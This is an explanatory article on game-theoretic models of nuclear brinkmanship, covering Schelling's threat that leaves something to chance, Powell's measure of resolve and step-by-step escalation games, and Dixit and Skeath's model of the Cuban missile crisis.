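# Formal models of brinkmanship after Schelling: Powell, Nalebuff, Dixit and Skeath

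## Why a threat of certain disaster fails, and what Schelling put in its place

Brinkmanship is the practice of pressing an opponent by creating a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. The economist Thomas Schelling developed the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), thinking mainly of nuclear crises between the United States and the Soviet Union. Schelling argued mostly in prose, and from the 1980s on game theorists turned his argument into games they could solve. They included the political scientist Robert Powell and the economists Barry Nalebuff, Avinash Dixit and Susan Skeath. Dixit and Skeath applied the argument to the Cuban missile crisis. The models differ chiefly in where the risk comes from. One side may fix it in advance, both may raise it step by step, or it may grow for as long as neither gives in. All of them start from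 the same puzzle about nuclear threats.

### The credibility problem

A threat is credible if the other side has reason to believe the threatener would carry it out after being defied. Schelling noted that credibility may depend on how much the threatener would lose by doing so. When two states both have secure second-strike forces (enough weapons to destroy an attacker even after absorbing a surprise attack), a state that carried out a threat of all-out nuclear attack would lose almost everything. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Powell (2003) asks how a state can credibly threaten a punishment that would bring about its own destruction. Both sides also have the same power to destroy, so it is not obvious why either should gain leverage from it.

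In *Some introductory notes on game theory*, the appendix to a 1990 book on deterrence, Powell reduces the doctrine of massive retaliation to two moves. The Soviet Union decides whether to challenge the status quo. If it does, the United States either submits or launches an all-out nuclear attack, which the Soviet Union answers in kind. If there is no challenge, both sides get a payoff of 0. If the United States submits, it gets −8 and the Soviet Union gets 8. Nuclear war gives each side −10.

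Solving such a game starts with the last move. Once the Soviet Union has challenged, the United States gets −10 if it attacks and −8 if it submits, so it submits. Soviet leaders can work this out beforehand. They expect 8 from a challenge and 0 from leaving things alone, so they challenge. The American threat to attack doesn't change their decision, however often officials repeat it.

The threat does pass the most basic test in game theory, because it can be part of an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In this equilibrium, the United States plans to attack if challenged, and the Soviet Union does not challenge. The Soviet Union would not gain by deviating, since a challenge would mean war. Nor would the United States, since it never has to act on its plan. Powell rejects this equilibrium because it rests on an attack that the United States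 would not make if the moment came. Game theorists exclude such cases by requiring subgame perfection, which means that a strategy must be a best reply from every point in the tree where a self-contained game begins. Only the equilibrium in which the Soviet Union challenges and the United States submits meets this condition.

Different payoffs reverse this result. In a variant of the game, Powell makes the United States relatively invulnerable, so that it loses only 5 in a war but 7 by submitting over a high stake. The United States would then do better to attack than to submit if challenged, so the Soviet Union does not challenge it. Massive retaliation made sense under those conditions, but no longer did once the Soviet Union could hit back hard enough.

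Strategists also described nuclear confrontation as a game of chicken, in which both players choose at the same time whether to stand firm or submit. Each player ranks prevailing first, then a compromise in which both submit, then submitting alone, and last the disaster in which both stand firm. Powell's illustrative payoffs for these outcomes are 1, 0, −1 and −5. The game has two equilibria in which one player stands firm and the other submits, and nothing in the game selects between them. In a third equilibrium, each player randomizes, standing firm with probability 0.2. Either choice then has an expected payoff of −0.2, so neither player can improve on the mixture, and disaster follows 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Powell is wary of reading much into this third equilibrium. If one player comes to value victory more, the opponent stands firm more often in it, while that player's own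 probability of standing firm stays the same.

Chicken does show why each side would like to look committed. If one player could prove it was certain to stand firm, the other would do best to submit. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described ways to do this in a March 1959 lecture, later published by the RAND Corporation as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968). A threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up forfeits that it would lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or seem (or be) irrational. Schelling discussed similar devices, such as a "trip wire" of forces across the enemy's path or a public pledge of national honor. All of these are hard to apply to nuclear war. A forfeit helps only if losing it would be worse than annihilation, and few governments would install a mechanism that took the final decision away from them. In *The Art of Commitment*,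 a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling also remarks that many territories "are just not worth a war".

### A threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling got around this problem by having the state threaten a step, such as mobilization, a blockade or a limited war, that might lead to nuclear war without anyone choosing it, rather than threaten to start a nuclear war itself. This is a probabilistic threat, meaning that defiance will bring a chance of disaster that the threatener cannot cancel afterwards.

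In *Arms and Influence* Schelling pictures two climbers roped together near a brink, one of whom wants to frighten the other into a concession. If the ground is firm, there is no wind and both climbers are steady, walking up to the edge achieves nothing, because only a deliberate jump could kill them and neither expects the other to jump. On loose ground, each step toward the edge raises the chance of a slip, and whoever slips will drag the other down. A climber who would never jump can still choose to stand where a fall is possible. Schelling's brink is also a slope rather than a sharp edge, so a climber can go some way down it. Joshi (2014) used Schelling's phrase *The brink is a curved slope* to head a selection of excerpts.

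Loss of control is essential to brinkmanship. In a crisis, Schelling wrote, "the participants are not fully in control of events". A climber who could always recover from a slip would do so, and the other climber, knowing this, would have nothing to fear. Similarly, a government that could call off escalation at the last second would face the choice between −10 and −8 again. Schelling therefore needed the state to decide early, when it is choosing a risk, and the disaster itself to happen without anyone choosing it.

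In Powell's payoffs for massive retaliation, the United States gets −10 from nuclear war, −8 from submission and 0 from the status quo, so it would submit rather than carry out a threat of certain war. But suppose it can answer a challenge with an action that carries a 50 percent chance of nuclear war and otherwise restores the status quo. The expected payoff is then −5, which is better than submission, so the United States would carry out this threat.

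Powell argues that the idea does not require governments to be bold. A government may hate every increase in risk and still accept the next one because backing down looks worse. He is answering a common misreading. The political scientist Richard Betts called the idea a "risk-maximizing approach", and the historian Marc Trachtenberg likewise took it to imply statesmen eager to outdo each other in taking risks. Whether events really can escape control as Schelling supposed is a separate, empirical question, which he did not study systematically. Later research on nuclear command and accidents, by Bruce Blair, Paul Bracken, Scott Sagan and others, did much to fill that gap.

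Schelling argued that higher stakes would let a state credibly run more risk. This is plausible, but he did not specify how much risk a given stake would support, or how much was needed to make the opponent give in. If both climbers are edging down the slope, his example does not show which of them will give in, or when. Answering these questions requires a measure of how much risk a player will bear.

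### Resolve

Three payoffs are enough to build one. Let w be a player's gain from prevailing, s its cost of submitting and d its cost of disaster, with d greater than s. (Both s and d are costs, so the payoffs themselves are −s and −d.) Offer the player a gamble: run a risk r of disaster, and if disaster does not happen, victory is certain. The gamble is worth w with probability 1 − r and −d with probability r. The player accepts if this is at least as good as submitting:

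w(1 − r) − dr ≥ −s

Collecting the terms in r gives w + s ≥ r(w + d). The largest risk that satisfies the condition is the player's resolve:

R = (w + s)/(w + d)

If w = 1, s = 1 and d = 19, then R = 2/20, or 10 percent. The expected payoff from gambling at that risk is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 19 = −1, the same as the payoff from submitting. The player would rather gamble at 9 percent and submit at 11 percent.

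The numerator is the distance between winning and submitting, and the denominator is the distance between winning and disaster. Multiplying all three payoffs by the same number therefore leaves R alone. Changing one at a time does not:

| Change from the base case | w | s | d | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | 19 | 10% |
| Victory worth twice as much | 2 | 1 | 19 | 14.3% |
| Submission twice as costly | 1 | 2 | 19 | 15% |
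| Disaster about twice as costly | 1 | 1 | 39 | 5% |
| Disaster about ten times as costly | 1 | 1 | 199 | 1% |

A larger gain from victory raises resolve a little less than an equal increase in the cost of submission, because w also appears in the denominator. If submission became as bad as disaster, R would reach 100 percent and the original threat of certain war would be credible. The bottom rows, where d is very large, matter most for nuclear crises. There, resolve falls almost in proportion as d grows, and even a state with a lot at stake will accept only a small risk.

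Ellsberg (1960) had already computed a threshold of this kind in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, a paper drawn from the 1959 lectures. He asked how likely an American first strike would have to seem before Soviet leaders preferred striking to waiting, and called that probability the "critical risk". The method is the same, finding the probability at which a player is indifferent between two courses, but Ellsberg applied it to pre-emption rather than to yielding to a threat, and the danger is a deliberate attack by the opponent. He wanted the Soviet critical risk to be high, because a low one meant that an ambiguous warning signal could make an attack look rational. Powell (1987) brought the two lines of thought together in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, using a bargaining model meant to put both resolve and critical risk on better game-theoretic foundations.

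### Why there is no crisis without uncertainty

Resolve is the highest risk of disaster a player would accept for a sure victory. Victory is rarely sure, and what a player does in an actual contest depends on what it expects of the opponent.

In the simplest case, each side knows both levels of resolve. Suppose one state has the base-case payoffs, so its resolve is 10 percent. Its rival has the same w and d but would lose 3 by submitting, so the rival's resolve is 4/20, or 20 percent. The weaker state knows that the rival can push the risk to 20 percent if it has to. Outlasting the rival at that level would be worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 19 = −3. Holding on for a while and quitting when the risk reaches 5 percent would be worth 0.95 × (−1) − 0.05 × 19 = −1.9. Giving in at once would be worth −1. So the weaker state gives in at once, or never starts the dispute, and neither side runs any risk. Powell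 adds that the two sides need only know which of them is more resolute, not the exact figures.

This conclusion depends on rising risk as well as known payoffs. Players in one-shot chicken also know each other's payoffs, but the game has an equilibrium in which the less resolute player stands firm and the more resolute one submits, as well as the mixed equilibrium with a 4 percent chance of disaster. In Powell's account, rising risk favors the more resolute state. At some level of risk above 10 percent, only that state would still go on, even for certain victory, and both states know this from the start.

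The massive-retaliation payoffs give a different result in a contest of this kind. The United States, defending the status quo, has w = 0, s = 8 and d = 10, for a resolve of 80 percent. The Soviet Union gains 8 by winning and loses nothing by desisting, so its resolve is 8/18, or 44 percent. If both sides knew this, the Soviet Union would not challenge. But these payoffs make nuclear war only slightly worse than a diplomatic defeat, which is hard to take seriously. If d is 1,000 instead of 10, the two resolves become 0.80 and 0.79 percent. The United States still has the higher resolve, but each government has to guess at the other's payoffs, and the gap is far too small for either to be confident about it.

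Game theorists call this a situation of incomplete information, in which at least one player does not know the other's type, meaning its private payoffs. A type might be "hard-line" or "soft", or any level of resolve along a scale. Theorists model this by having chance assign the types at the start. Each player learns only its own type and the probability of each type the other might be. An equilibrium must then include beliefs as well as strategies, and wherever possible the beliefs must match what the strategies would lead an observer to expect.

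*Some introductory notes on game theory* gives a small example. The United States would lose 5 in a war. It would lose 7 by submitting if it cares a great deal about the issue and 3 if it does not, so it would fight in the first case and submit in the second. The Soviet Union cannot tell which case it faces. It gains 5 if its challenge succeeds and loses 10 in a war, so a challenge is worthwhile only if 5(1 − p) − 10p is above zero, where p is the probability it assigns to the United States fighting. This requires p to be below one third. An American government that would in fact submit is therefore safe as long as Soviet leaders put the probability that it would fight above one third.

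Players also revise their beliefs as they see each other act. In another of Powell's examples, a defender thinks there is a 25 percent chance that its challenger is determined. Determined challengers always dispute the status quo, and weak ones do so one time in ten. After seeing a challenge, the defender should raise its estimate to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1), or about 77 percent. A weak challenger therefore has a reason to imitate a determined one.

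In brinkmanship, each side's resolve depends on payoffs the other cannot see, so each may reasonably think itself the more resolute. Both then have reason to enter the contest and expect the other to back down. Each time neither backs down, both raise their estimate of the other's resolve, but by then they have already run some risk of disaster.

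## A threat with a fixed chance of war: Dixit and Skeath's model

The simplest game with this kind of uncertainty has one threatener, one threat and an opponent of unknown type. The threatener first fixes the chance of war, and the opponent then decides whether to give in. Dixit and Skeath use such a game to model the Cuban missile crisis in *Brinkmanship*, a chapter in the fourth edition of their textbook *Games of Strategy*.

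### The crisis of October 1962

In the late summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, within range of Washington and most large American cities. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites on October 14 and 15. President John F. Kennedy and a group of advisers called ExComm spent the next week choosing between an air strike and a naval blockade. On October 22 Kennedy announced the blockade on television and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles already in Cuba.

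On October 26 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, privately offered to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. The next day he publicly asked that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey. That same day a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 over Cuba, and Washington was planning an air strike for early the following week. Kennedy offered to promise not to invade and, secretly, to remove the missiles from Turkey some months later. He wanted an answer within a day. On October 28 Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

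Washington did not know how far the Soviets would go, or that the Presidium, the top Soviet decision-making body, had decided on October 22 not to let the crisis lead to war. Kennedy put the chance that the blockade would lead to war "between one out of three and even".

### Threatening certain war

When the game starts, the missiles are already in Cuba. The United States either accepts them or threatens war, and after a threat the Soviets either withdraw or defy it. Dixit and Skeath allow for two types of Soviet leadership and score the outcomes as follows:

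| Outcome | United States | Soft Soviets | Hard-line Soviets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviets withdraw | 1 | −4 | −8 |
| Missiles stay | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| War | −10 | −8 | −4 |

Soft Soviets would rather withdraw than fight, and hard-liners would rather fight than withdraw. Let p be the probability that the Soviets are hard-liners. A threat of certain war then gives the United States −10 with probability p and 1 with probability 1 − p, which comes to 1 − 11p. Accepting the missiles gives −2. The threat is worth making only if

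1 − 11p > −2, or p < 3/11 ≈ 0.27

This cutoff equals American resolve, (w + s)/(w + d), with w = 1, s = 2 and d = 10. The two are equal because the threat is the same gamble that defines resolve. War follows if the Soviets are hard-liners, and the United States wins outright if they are soft.

Credibility plays no part in the result, because Dixit and Skeath assume that reputation or delegation has already bound the United States to its threat. War therefore follows defiance automatically, although a government with these payoffs would rather live with the missiles than start a war. Schelling's difficulty was that nobody would believe a threat of certain war, whereas Dixit and Skeath's is that even a believable one may be too dangerous to make. They take Kennedy's estimate of one third to one half as the range for p, all of which is above the 0.27 threshold.

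### Threatening a chance of war

Suppose the United States can instead set a probability q that Soviet defiance will lead to war. With probability 1 − q, defiance leads the United States to give up, and the missiles stay. Dixit and Skeath compare this to Russian roulette, in which a player loads one chamber of a revolver and can't take the bullet back after pulling the trigger.

Defiance is now worth −8q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − 10q to soft Soviets, and withdrawal is still worth −4. They withdraw only if

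2 − 10q < −4, or q > 0.6

This is the effectiveness condition, which sets the lower limit on the threat's risk. The limit equals the soft Soviets' resolve, which is (w + s)/(w + d) = 6/10 = 0.6, since they have w = 2, s = 4 and d = 8. Hard-liners get 2 − 6q from defying, which is never below −4, and −8 from backing down, so they defy at any q.

The United States expects −10q − 2(1 − q) = −2 − 8q if the Soviets defy it. With an effective threat this happens only when they are hard-liners, so making the threat beats accepting the missiles if

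p(−2 − 8q) + (1 − p) > −2, or q < 0.375(1 − p)/p

This upper limit is the acceptability condition. The limit falls as p rises, because a threat that is more likely to be defied has to carry less risk.

Both conditions can hold only if p is below about 0.38. Below 0.27, the United States could accept even a threat of certain war, though it would still do better with the smallest q that works. Between 0.27 and 0.38, a threat of certain war is too dangerous, but a probabilistic threat can succeed. Above 0.38, any threat large enough to move soft Soviets is too dangerous to make, and the United States does best to accept the missiles.

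War requires both hard-line Soviets and bad luck, so its overall probability is pq, not q. If p is 0.35 and q is 0.6, that is 21 percent. The Soviets withdraw 65 percent of the time, and in the remaining 14 percent the United States backs down. The expected American payoff from the threat is −1.73, against −2 for doing nothing and −2.85 for threatening certain war, so in the model the United States accepts a one-in-five risk of nuclear war for a very small expected gain. (The chapter does not give these three payoffs or the 21 percent, but they follow from its numbers.)

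### How much the payoffs matter

Dixit and Skeath call their payoffs rough guesswork, and it's hard to see how anyone could do much better. According to a 1989 Los Angeles Times article about a Moscow meeting on the Cuban missile crisis, nobody at the meeting or in October 1962 could quantify an acceptable risk of nuclear war.

The table below shows how the solutions to the two conditions change with the payoffs. The chapter supplies the first three figures of the top row, the 70 percent, and the 0.03. The remaining figures are new calculations.

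| Change in payoffs | Lowest effective q | Certain war acceptable if p is below | Brinkmanship possible if p is below | Overall risk of war at that last limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% | 0.27 | 0.38 | 23% |
| Soft Soviets rate withdrawal at −5 | 70% | 0.27 | 0.35 | 24% |
| United States rates war at −12 | 60% | 0.23 | 0.33 | 20% |
| United States rates the missiles staying at −4 | 60% | 0.45 | 0.58 | 35% |
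| United States and soft Soviets both rate war at −100 | 6% | 0.03 | 0.34 | 2% |

Small changes can reverse the advice. If soft Soviets find withdrawal slightly more humiliating than Kennedy thinks, a threat with q = 0.65 fails against both types. The −12 comes from an end-of-chapter exercise on whether Kennedy would still have had a workable threat. He would not, because the limit on p drops to one third, the bottom of his range.

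Kennedy's own words give the −4 some support. Barton Bernstein, in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, quotes him telling ExComm on October 16 that if the Soviets went ahead after his public warnings "and then we do nothing, then I think our risks increase". In the base model, doing nothing has a certain payoff of −2 and carries no danger of war. If it would have made a worse confrontation more likely later, perhaps over Berlin, then −2 is too mild, and with −4 Kennedy's whole range for p falls where brinkmanship can work.

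The last row matters most for interpreting the 60 percent figure, which is so high because the soft Soviets rate war at −8 and withdrawal at −4, making nuclear war only twice as bad as an embarrassing retreat. With war rated at −100 instead, the required q falls to 6/102, or about 6 percent. A threat of certain war is then unacceptable unless hard-liners are very unlikely, so in nearly all the cases where any threat works, it must be a probabilistic one. The upper limit on p hardly changes. It approaches one third as war gets worse for both sides, because the soft Soviets have twice as much at stake (from −4 to 2) as the United States (from −2 to 1).

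### Starting low

Kennedy knew neither p nor the soft Soviets' payoffs, and he could not be sure what q his actions created. Dixit and Skeath give an example in which he believes p is 0.35 and chooses q = 0.65, safely between the limits of 0.6 and 0.7. The threat is more dangerous than Kennedy would accept if an aggressive general pushes the true q to 0.8, or if p is really 0.4.

Dixit and Skeath advise starting with a risk of war below either side's limit and raising it gradually. Kennedy's television speech might carry a risk of 1 percent, and the start of the blockade somewhat more. Leaking plans for bombing would raise the risk again. Eventually the Soviets reach their limit and withdraw, or the United States reaches its own and gives in, unless war comes first.

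This is sensible advice, but it goes beyond the game they solved. In that game soft Soviets defy any threat below 60 percent, just as hard-liners do, so Kennedy learns nothing about their type from defiance at 10 or 30 percent. He would learn something only if there were more than two types, with different limits. The risks are also cumulative: if three successive steps carry separate risks of 1, 10 and 30 percent, the chance of war over all three is nearly 38 percent. A player who expects further steps should take that into account from the start, but a single fixed q doesn't allow for this.

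The threat also works only if compliance reduces the danger. Suppose a risk r of war remains after the Soviets withdraw. Withdrawal is then worth −4 − 4r to soft Soviets, and the effectiveness condition becomes q > 0.6 + 0.4r. (This formula is not in the chapter, which makes the point in words.) A remaining risk of 25 percent raises the required q to 70 percent. If withdrawal does not reduce the risk at all, so that r equals q, no threat can work.

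Dixit and Skeath think this may have been a real problem in 1962. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted their air strike after Khrushchev's announcement, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, wanted to "just go in there today and knock 'em off". If Khrushchev had believed that Kennedy could not restrain such men, he would have had little to gain by giving in.

The political scientists Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott describe a related weakness of the "madman theory" in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023). President Richard Nixon wanted North Vietnam to think that he might do anything to end the war. An opponent who believes this has no reason to expect that giving in will make them safe. The North Vietnamese thought Nixon was calculating and did not believe the act.

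### Who controls the risk?

In the model, Kennedy must choose q and then be unable to go back on it, as in Schelling's argument. But if he gives up too much control, the risk may exceed what he is willing to accept. He needs what Dixit and Skeath call "controlled lack of control".

Dixit and Skeath trace the risk of war to divided command. Neither government acted as a single player, and subordinates on both sides did things their leaders had not wanted. The US Navy mostly followed its standard blockade procedures, although Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had told it to use a gentler version. LeMay sent nuclear bombers past their usual turnaround points toward Soviet airspace without Kennedy's authorization. The officer who shot down the U-2 over Cuba read his orders more broadly than Moscow intended. Once the blockade had begun, Kennedy could honestly say that he did not fully control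 where it would lead.

That explains well how a risk could bind him, but much less well how he could set the risk at 60 percent rather than 20 or 80. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, drop the idea that he could, and use a thirteen-day model in which the risk rises outside either side's control. They also show that contemporary estimates of the chance of war differed widely. Kennedy put it at 20 percent on the day the blockade took effect. Ellsberg, then a junior member of a working group, and his immediate superiors put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Ellsberg later decided that the higher estimates were right, and that junior staff had not known how much control their leaders were losing.

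Some of the danger could not have worked as a threat, because the other side didn't know about it. The US Navy didn't know that one Soviet submarine near the blockade line carried a nuclear torpedo. Foreign Affairs' *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50* adds that the Soviet commander in Cuba could have launched short-range nuclear weapons without further codes or commands from Moscow. In the model, by contrast, both players know q. A hidden danger makes war more likely without giving anyone a reason to yield, and it leads governments to accept risks they would refuse if they understood them.

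Pauly and McDermott object to treating the risk of war as a lottery. They argue that an accident doesn't start a nuclear war until some leader decides how to respond to it. In their view, the uncertainty comes from whether a frightened or angry leader will control himself and his subordinates and read the other side correctly. On this view, a threat can be credible even though the leader who makes it keeps the final choice, because the opponent can't count on that choice being rational.

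The submarine incident involved both chance and choice. Dixit and colleagues retell Serhii Plokhy's recent account, in which American aircraft dropped flares to photograph the surfaced submarine and its crew thought they were under attack. The captain ordered a dive and had the torpedo prepared for firing. Another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, was still outside because a man with a searchlight had gotten stuck ahead of him in the conning tower. Arkhipov saw an American destroyer signal an apology and told the captain, who canceled the order. The flares and the delay were chance, but the captain made decisions before and after them.

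If Pauly and McDermott are right, q is partly a guess about someone's temper, and the two sides may guess differently. The threat's effectiveness depends on Khrushchev's estimate of q, and its acceptability depends on Kennedy's. Pauly and McDermott also note that people tend to think an adversary more unified than it is. This is a problem for the appeal to divided command, which frightens an opponent only if he can see the division. The evidence from 1962 is mixed, though. Members of ExComm took Khrushchev's tougher second letter as a sign that hard-liners were pressing him or had even taken over, but the Presidium had approved both letters.

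### Does the model fit 1962?

Dixit and Skeath report Kennedy's estimate of "between one out of three and even" as the chance that the blockade would lead to war, but then use it as p, the chance that the Soviets were hard-liners. Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, also gives it as the odds of war. In the model, the chance of war is pq, which equals p only when the threat is of certain war (q = 1).

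The estimate conflicts with the model if it is read as pq. With q at 0.6, an overall risk of one third would require p to be at least 0.56, far above the 0.38 limit. With the original payoffs, the United States never gains from a threat whose overall risk is above 3/11, whatever the values of p and q. Kennedy may have run a larger risk than the model can justify, or he may have cared more about the missiles than a payoff of −2 implies. Rating them at −4 raises the ceiling to 5/11, or 45 percent, which covers most of his range. The risk may also have grown larger than he intended.

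The political scientist Frank Zagare goes further in *A Game-Theoretic History of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2014), which reviews earlier game-theoretic explanations of the crisis. He finds Schelling's explanation empirically and theoretically inconsistent with the consensus interpretation, which holds that the crisis ended in a compromise. A contest in risk-taking ends with a winner and a loser, or in war. Zagare also sees little evidence that either leader carefully adjusted the risk to force the other to concede.

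Dixit and Skeath's model is open to both criticisms. Including a bargain in the payoffs partly answers the first. The promise not to invade and the deal over Turkey made withdrawal less painful for Khrushchev. If they raised his payoff for withdrawing from −4 to −3, the lowest effective q would fall from 60 to 50 percent. But this doesn't explain why the two sides settled on those terms. Divided command helps with the second criticism, since subordinates can create danger without any leader fine-tuning it. This preserves Schelling's idea of a risk nobody fully controls, but it means q is no longer a number Kennedy picked.

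The model is also one-sided, since only the United States can create a risk and only Soviet payoffs are hidden. In reality, Khrushchev was also trying to work out Kennedy's type. After sending a conciliatory letter on October 26, he seems to have been encouraged by the Navy's mild enforcement of the blockade and by dovish articles in American newspapers, and he demanded more the next day. By staying in the contest, he also added to the danger Kennedy faced.

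## Raising the risk step by step: Powell's models

Powell's games, unlike Dixit and Skeath's model, let both sides add to the danger one step at a time, with incomplete information about resolve. Powell published the first in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987). *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988) analyzes a crisis in which each state is unsure of the other's resolve. Powell's book *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990) develops the approach further.

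### Who moves, and what a move does

A potential challenger moves first, either accepting the status quo or disputing it. If it disputes the status quo, the defender can submit or take a step toward the brink, which raises the risk of nuclear war. If the defender takes that step and disaster does not follow, the challenger can similarly back down or go further. The crisis ends when one side gives in or disaster occurs.

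In *The dynamics of nuclear brinkmanship*, the book's third chapter, Powell describes the available steps as limited options that differ in the "autonomous risk" they create, meaning risk that nobody controls once it exists. He also keeps the crisis short to make the algebra manageable. In the longest possible crisis, the challenger disputes the status quo, each side takes two steps, and the defender then submits.

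### One step, worked out

The arithmetic of a single step shows why resolve doesn't settle what a state will do. (The numbers in this example are not Powell's.) Suppose a step carries a risk f of disaster. If disaster does not happen, the rival quits with probability q. If the rival holds on instead, the state will submit at its next turn. Submitting now is worth −s, so the step is worth taking only if

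−fd + (1 − f)[qw − (1 − q)s] ≥ −s

Solving for q gives

q ≥ f(d − s)/((1 − f)(w + s))

With w = 1, s = 1, d = 19 and f = 5 percent, the right-hand side is 0.9/1.9, or about 47 percent. The state should therefore take the step only if it thinks the rival is at least that likely to quit, even though the 5 percent risk is only half its resolve of 10 percent.

Resolve does set a ceiling. Since q cannot be greater than 1, f(d − s) cannot be greater than (1 − f)(w + s), and collecting the terms in f gives

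f ≤ (w + s)/(w + d) = R

A state will run a risk equal to its full resolve only if the rival is certain to quit. Below that ceiling, the required chance of quitting equals the odds of disaster, f/(1 − f), divided by R/(1 − R). The payoffs matter only through R:

| Risk of the step | Required chance of quitting if R = 10% | Required chance of quitting if R = 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9% | 4% |
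| 2% | 18% | 8% |
| 5% | 47% | 21% |
| 10% | 100% | 44% |
| 15% | No chance is high enough | 71% |

Small steps are much easier to justify than large ones, although ten steps of 1 percent add up to a risk of nearly 10 percent. The table also makes a step look a little easier to justify than it is in Powell's games. There, a rival holds on by taking a step of its own, which may bring disaster before the first state can submit. If the rival's step also carries a 5 percent risk, the 47 percent rises to 64 percent.

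### Learning from a rival that holds on

How likely the rival is to quit depends on its type. Suppose the state with 10 percent resolve thinks there is a 25 percent chance that its rival is resolute and will not quit. Irresolute rivals quit just often enough to make each 5 percent step barely worth taking. (This again leaves out the risk from the rival's own steps.)

For the first step, the rival's overall chance of quitting has to be 47 percent, so irresolute rivals quit 63 percent of the time. If the rival holds on, the state should raise its estimate that the rival is resolute from 25 to 47.5 percent. A second step is then worthwhile only if irresolute rivals quit 90 percent of the time. If the rival holds on again, the estimate rises to 90 percent. Even if all irresolute rivals now quit, the overall chance of quitting would be only 10 percent, far below the required 47 percent, so the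 state gives up.

*Stability and longer brinkmanship crises*, the fourth chapter of Powell's book, finds a similar pattern in a game with no fixed limit on the number of steps. States generally become less likely to escalate as the crisis goes on, and each grows more confident that the other is resolute. If both are irresolute, their misperception worsens throughout the crisis. In the example, an irresolute rival that survives both rounds has wrongly convinced the state that it is almost certainly resolute.

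States reason correctly when they infer that a rival that keeps escalating is more likely to be resolute. But their estimates are most wrong in crises where two bluffers have kept escalating.

### Why more resolve may not help

Powell found in 1987 that the less resolute state sometimes prevails in a brinkmanship crisis, and that some states are more likely to escalate against a more resolute adversary. Many earlier analyses based on critical risk had suggested that they would be less likely to. In 1988 he found that greater resolve may make a state less likely to prevail and may lower its expected payoff. He also found that reducing misperception may make a crisis less stable, and that giving a potential challenger a larger stake in the status quo may not make a challenge less likely.

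A smaller game, with no rising risk, helps explain these results. *Some introductory notes on game theory* uses it to show how beliefs and strategies depend on each other. A challenger either disputes the status quo or leaves it alone. If it disputes the status quo, the defender resists or submits, and if the defender resists, the challenger attacks or backs down. A determined challenger would attack and a weak one would back down, but the defender cannot tell which it faces.

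| Outcome | Challenger | Defender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No challenge | 0 | 0 |
| Defender submits | 10 | −10 |
| Defender resists and challenger backs down | −10 | 10 |
| War | −5 if determined, −15 if weak | −15 |

Powell's appendix does not solve this game, but the payoffs are enough to do so. Suppose a quarter of potential challengers are determined. The defender gains by resisting only if it thinks the chance of facing a determined challenger is below 80 percent. In one equilibrium, determined challengers always dispute the status quo, weak ones bluff one time in twelve, and the defender resists half the time. Bluffing at that rate puts the defender's estimate at exactly 80 percent, so it is indifferent between resisting and submitting. Resistance half the time makes a weak challenger indifferent between bluffing and staying quiet. (There is also an equilibrium without any challenges,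 in which the defender would assume that a challenger was probably weak. This is hard to defend, since determined challengers have less to fear from resistance.)

The next table changes one payoff at a time:

| Change | Weak challengers bluff | Chance of a challenge | Defender resists | Defender prevails if challenged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8% | 31% | 50% | 10% |
| Submission costs the defender 13 | 3% | 27% | 50% | 4% |
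| Status quo is worth 4 to the challenger | 8% | 31% | 30% | 6% |

In the second row, the defender's resolve rises from 80 to 92 percent. Fewer weak challengers bluff, so a challenger is more likely to be determined, and the defender's chance of prevailing once challenged falls from 10 to 4 percent. Its expected payoff over the whole game also falls, from −3.1 to −3.5, partly because submitting is now worse for it. The defender is now more resolute than a weak challenger, whose resolve is only 80 percent, yet it submits half the time when a weak challenger bluffs.

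Greater resolve still helps here because it makes challenges rarer. A study of crises alone would miss this benefit, since it would leave out the disputes that never began. The second row also suggests one explanation for another 1988 finding, that crises involving severe conflicts of interest are less likely than others. When the defender has more to lose, a bluff is less likely to succeed.

The third row shows why a better status quo may not discourage a challenge. A challenger with more to lose needs a better chance of success, and it gets one because the defender resists less often. The overall chance of a challenge stays at 31 percent.

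Similar reasoning explains why a state may escalate more against a resolute adversary. In the one-step calculation, a rival with a resolve of 10 percent will risk a 5 percent step only if there is at least a 47 percent chance that the state will quit. A rival with a resolve of 20 percent needs only a 21 percent chance. To keep the rival indifferent, the state therefore has to hold on 79 percent of the time against the more resolute rival, compared with 53 percent against the less resolute one.

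Misperception can keep the peace. In Powell's massive-retaliation example, Soviet leaders can overestimate an American government's willingness to fight, in which case better intelligence would lead to a challenge. Two irresolute states that each overestimate the other's resolve may also avoid a dispute, and correcting both errors would give each a reason to risk a challenge.

### Do these results depend on randomizing?

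Several of these explanations rely, awkwardly, on mixed strategies, in which players randomize between moves. A weak challenger that is indifferent between bluffing and staying quiet has no reason of its own to bluff exactly one time in twelve. It does so in equilibrium because that rate keeps the defender indifferent. Governments don't usually decide by chance whether to start a nuclear crisis, and if they did, it is hard to see why they would choose the probabilities that keep the other side indifferent.

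In *Some introductory notes on game theory*, Powell calls the interpretation of mixed strategies "fraught with difficulties" and says readers should treat his own interpretations of the brinkmanship and limited-retaliation models cautiously. He suggests checking whether a finding holds in a wide variety of models.

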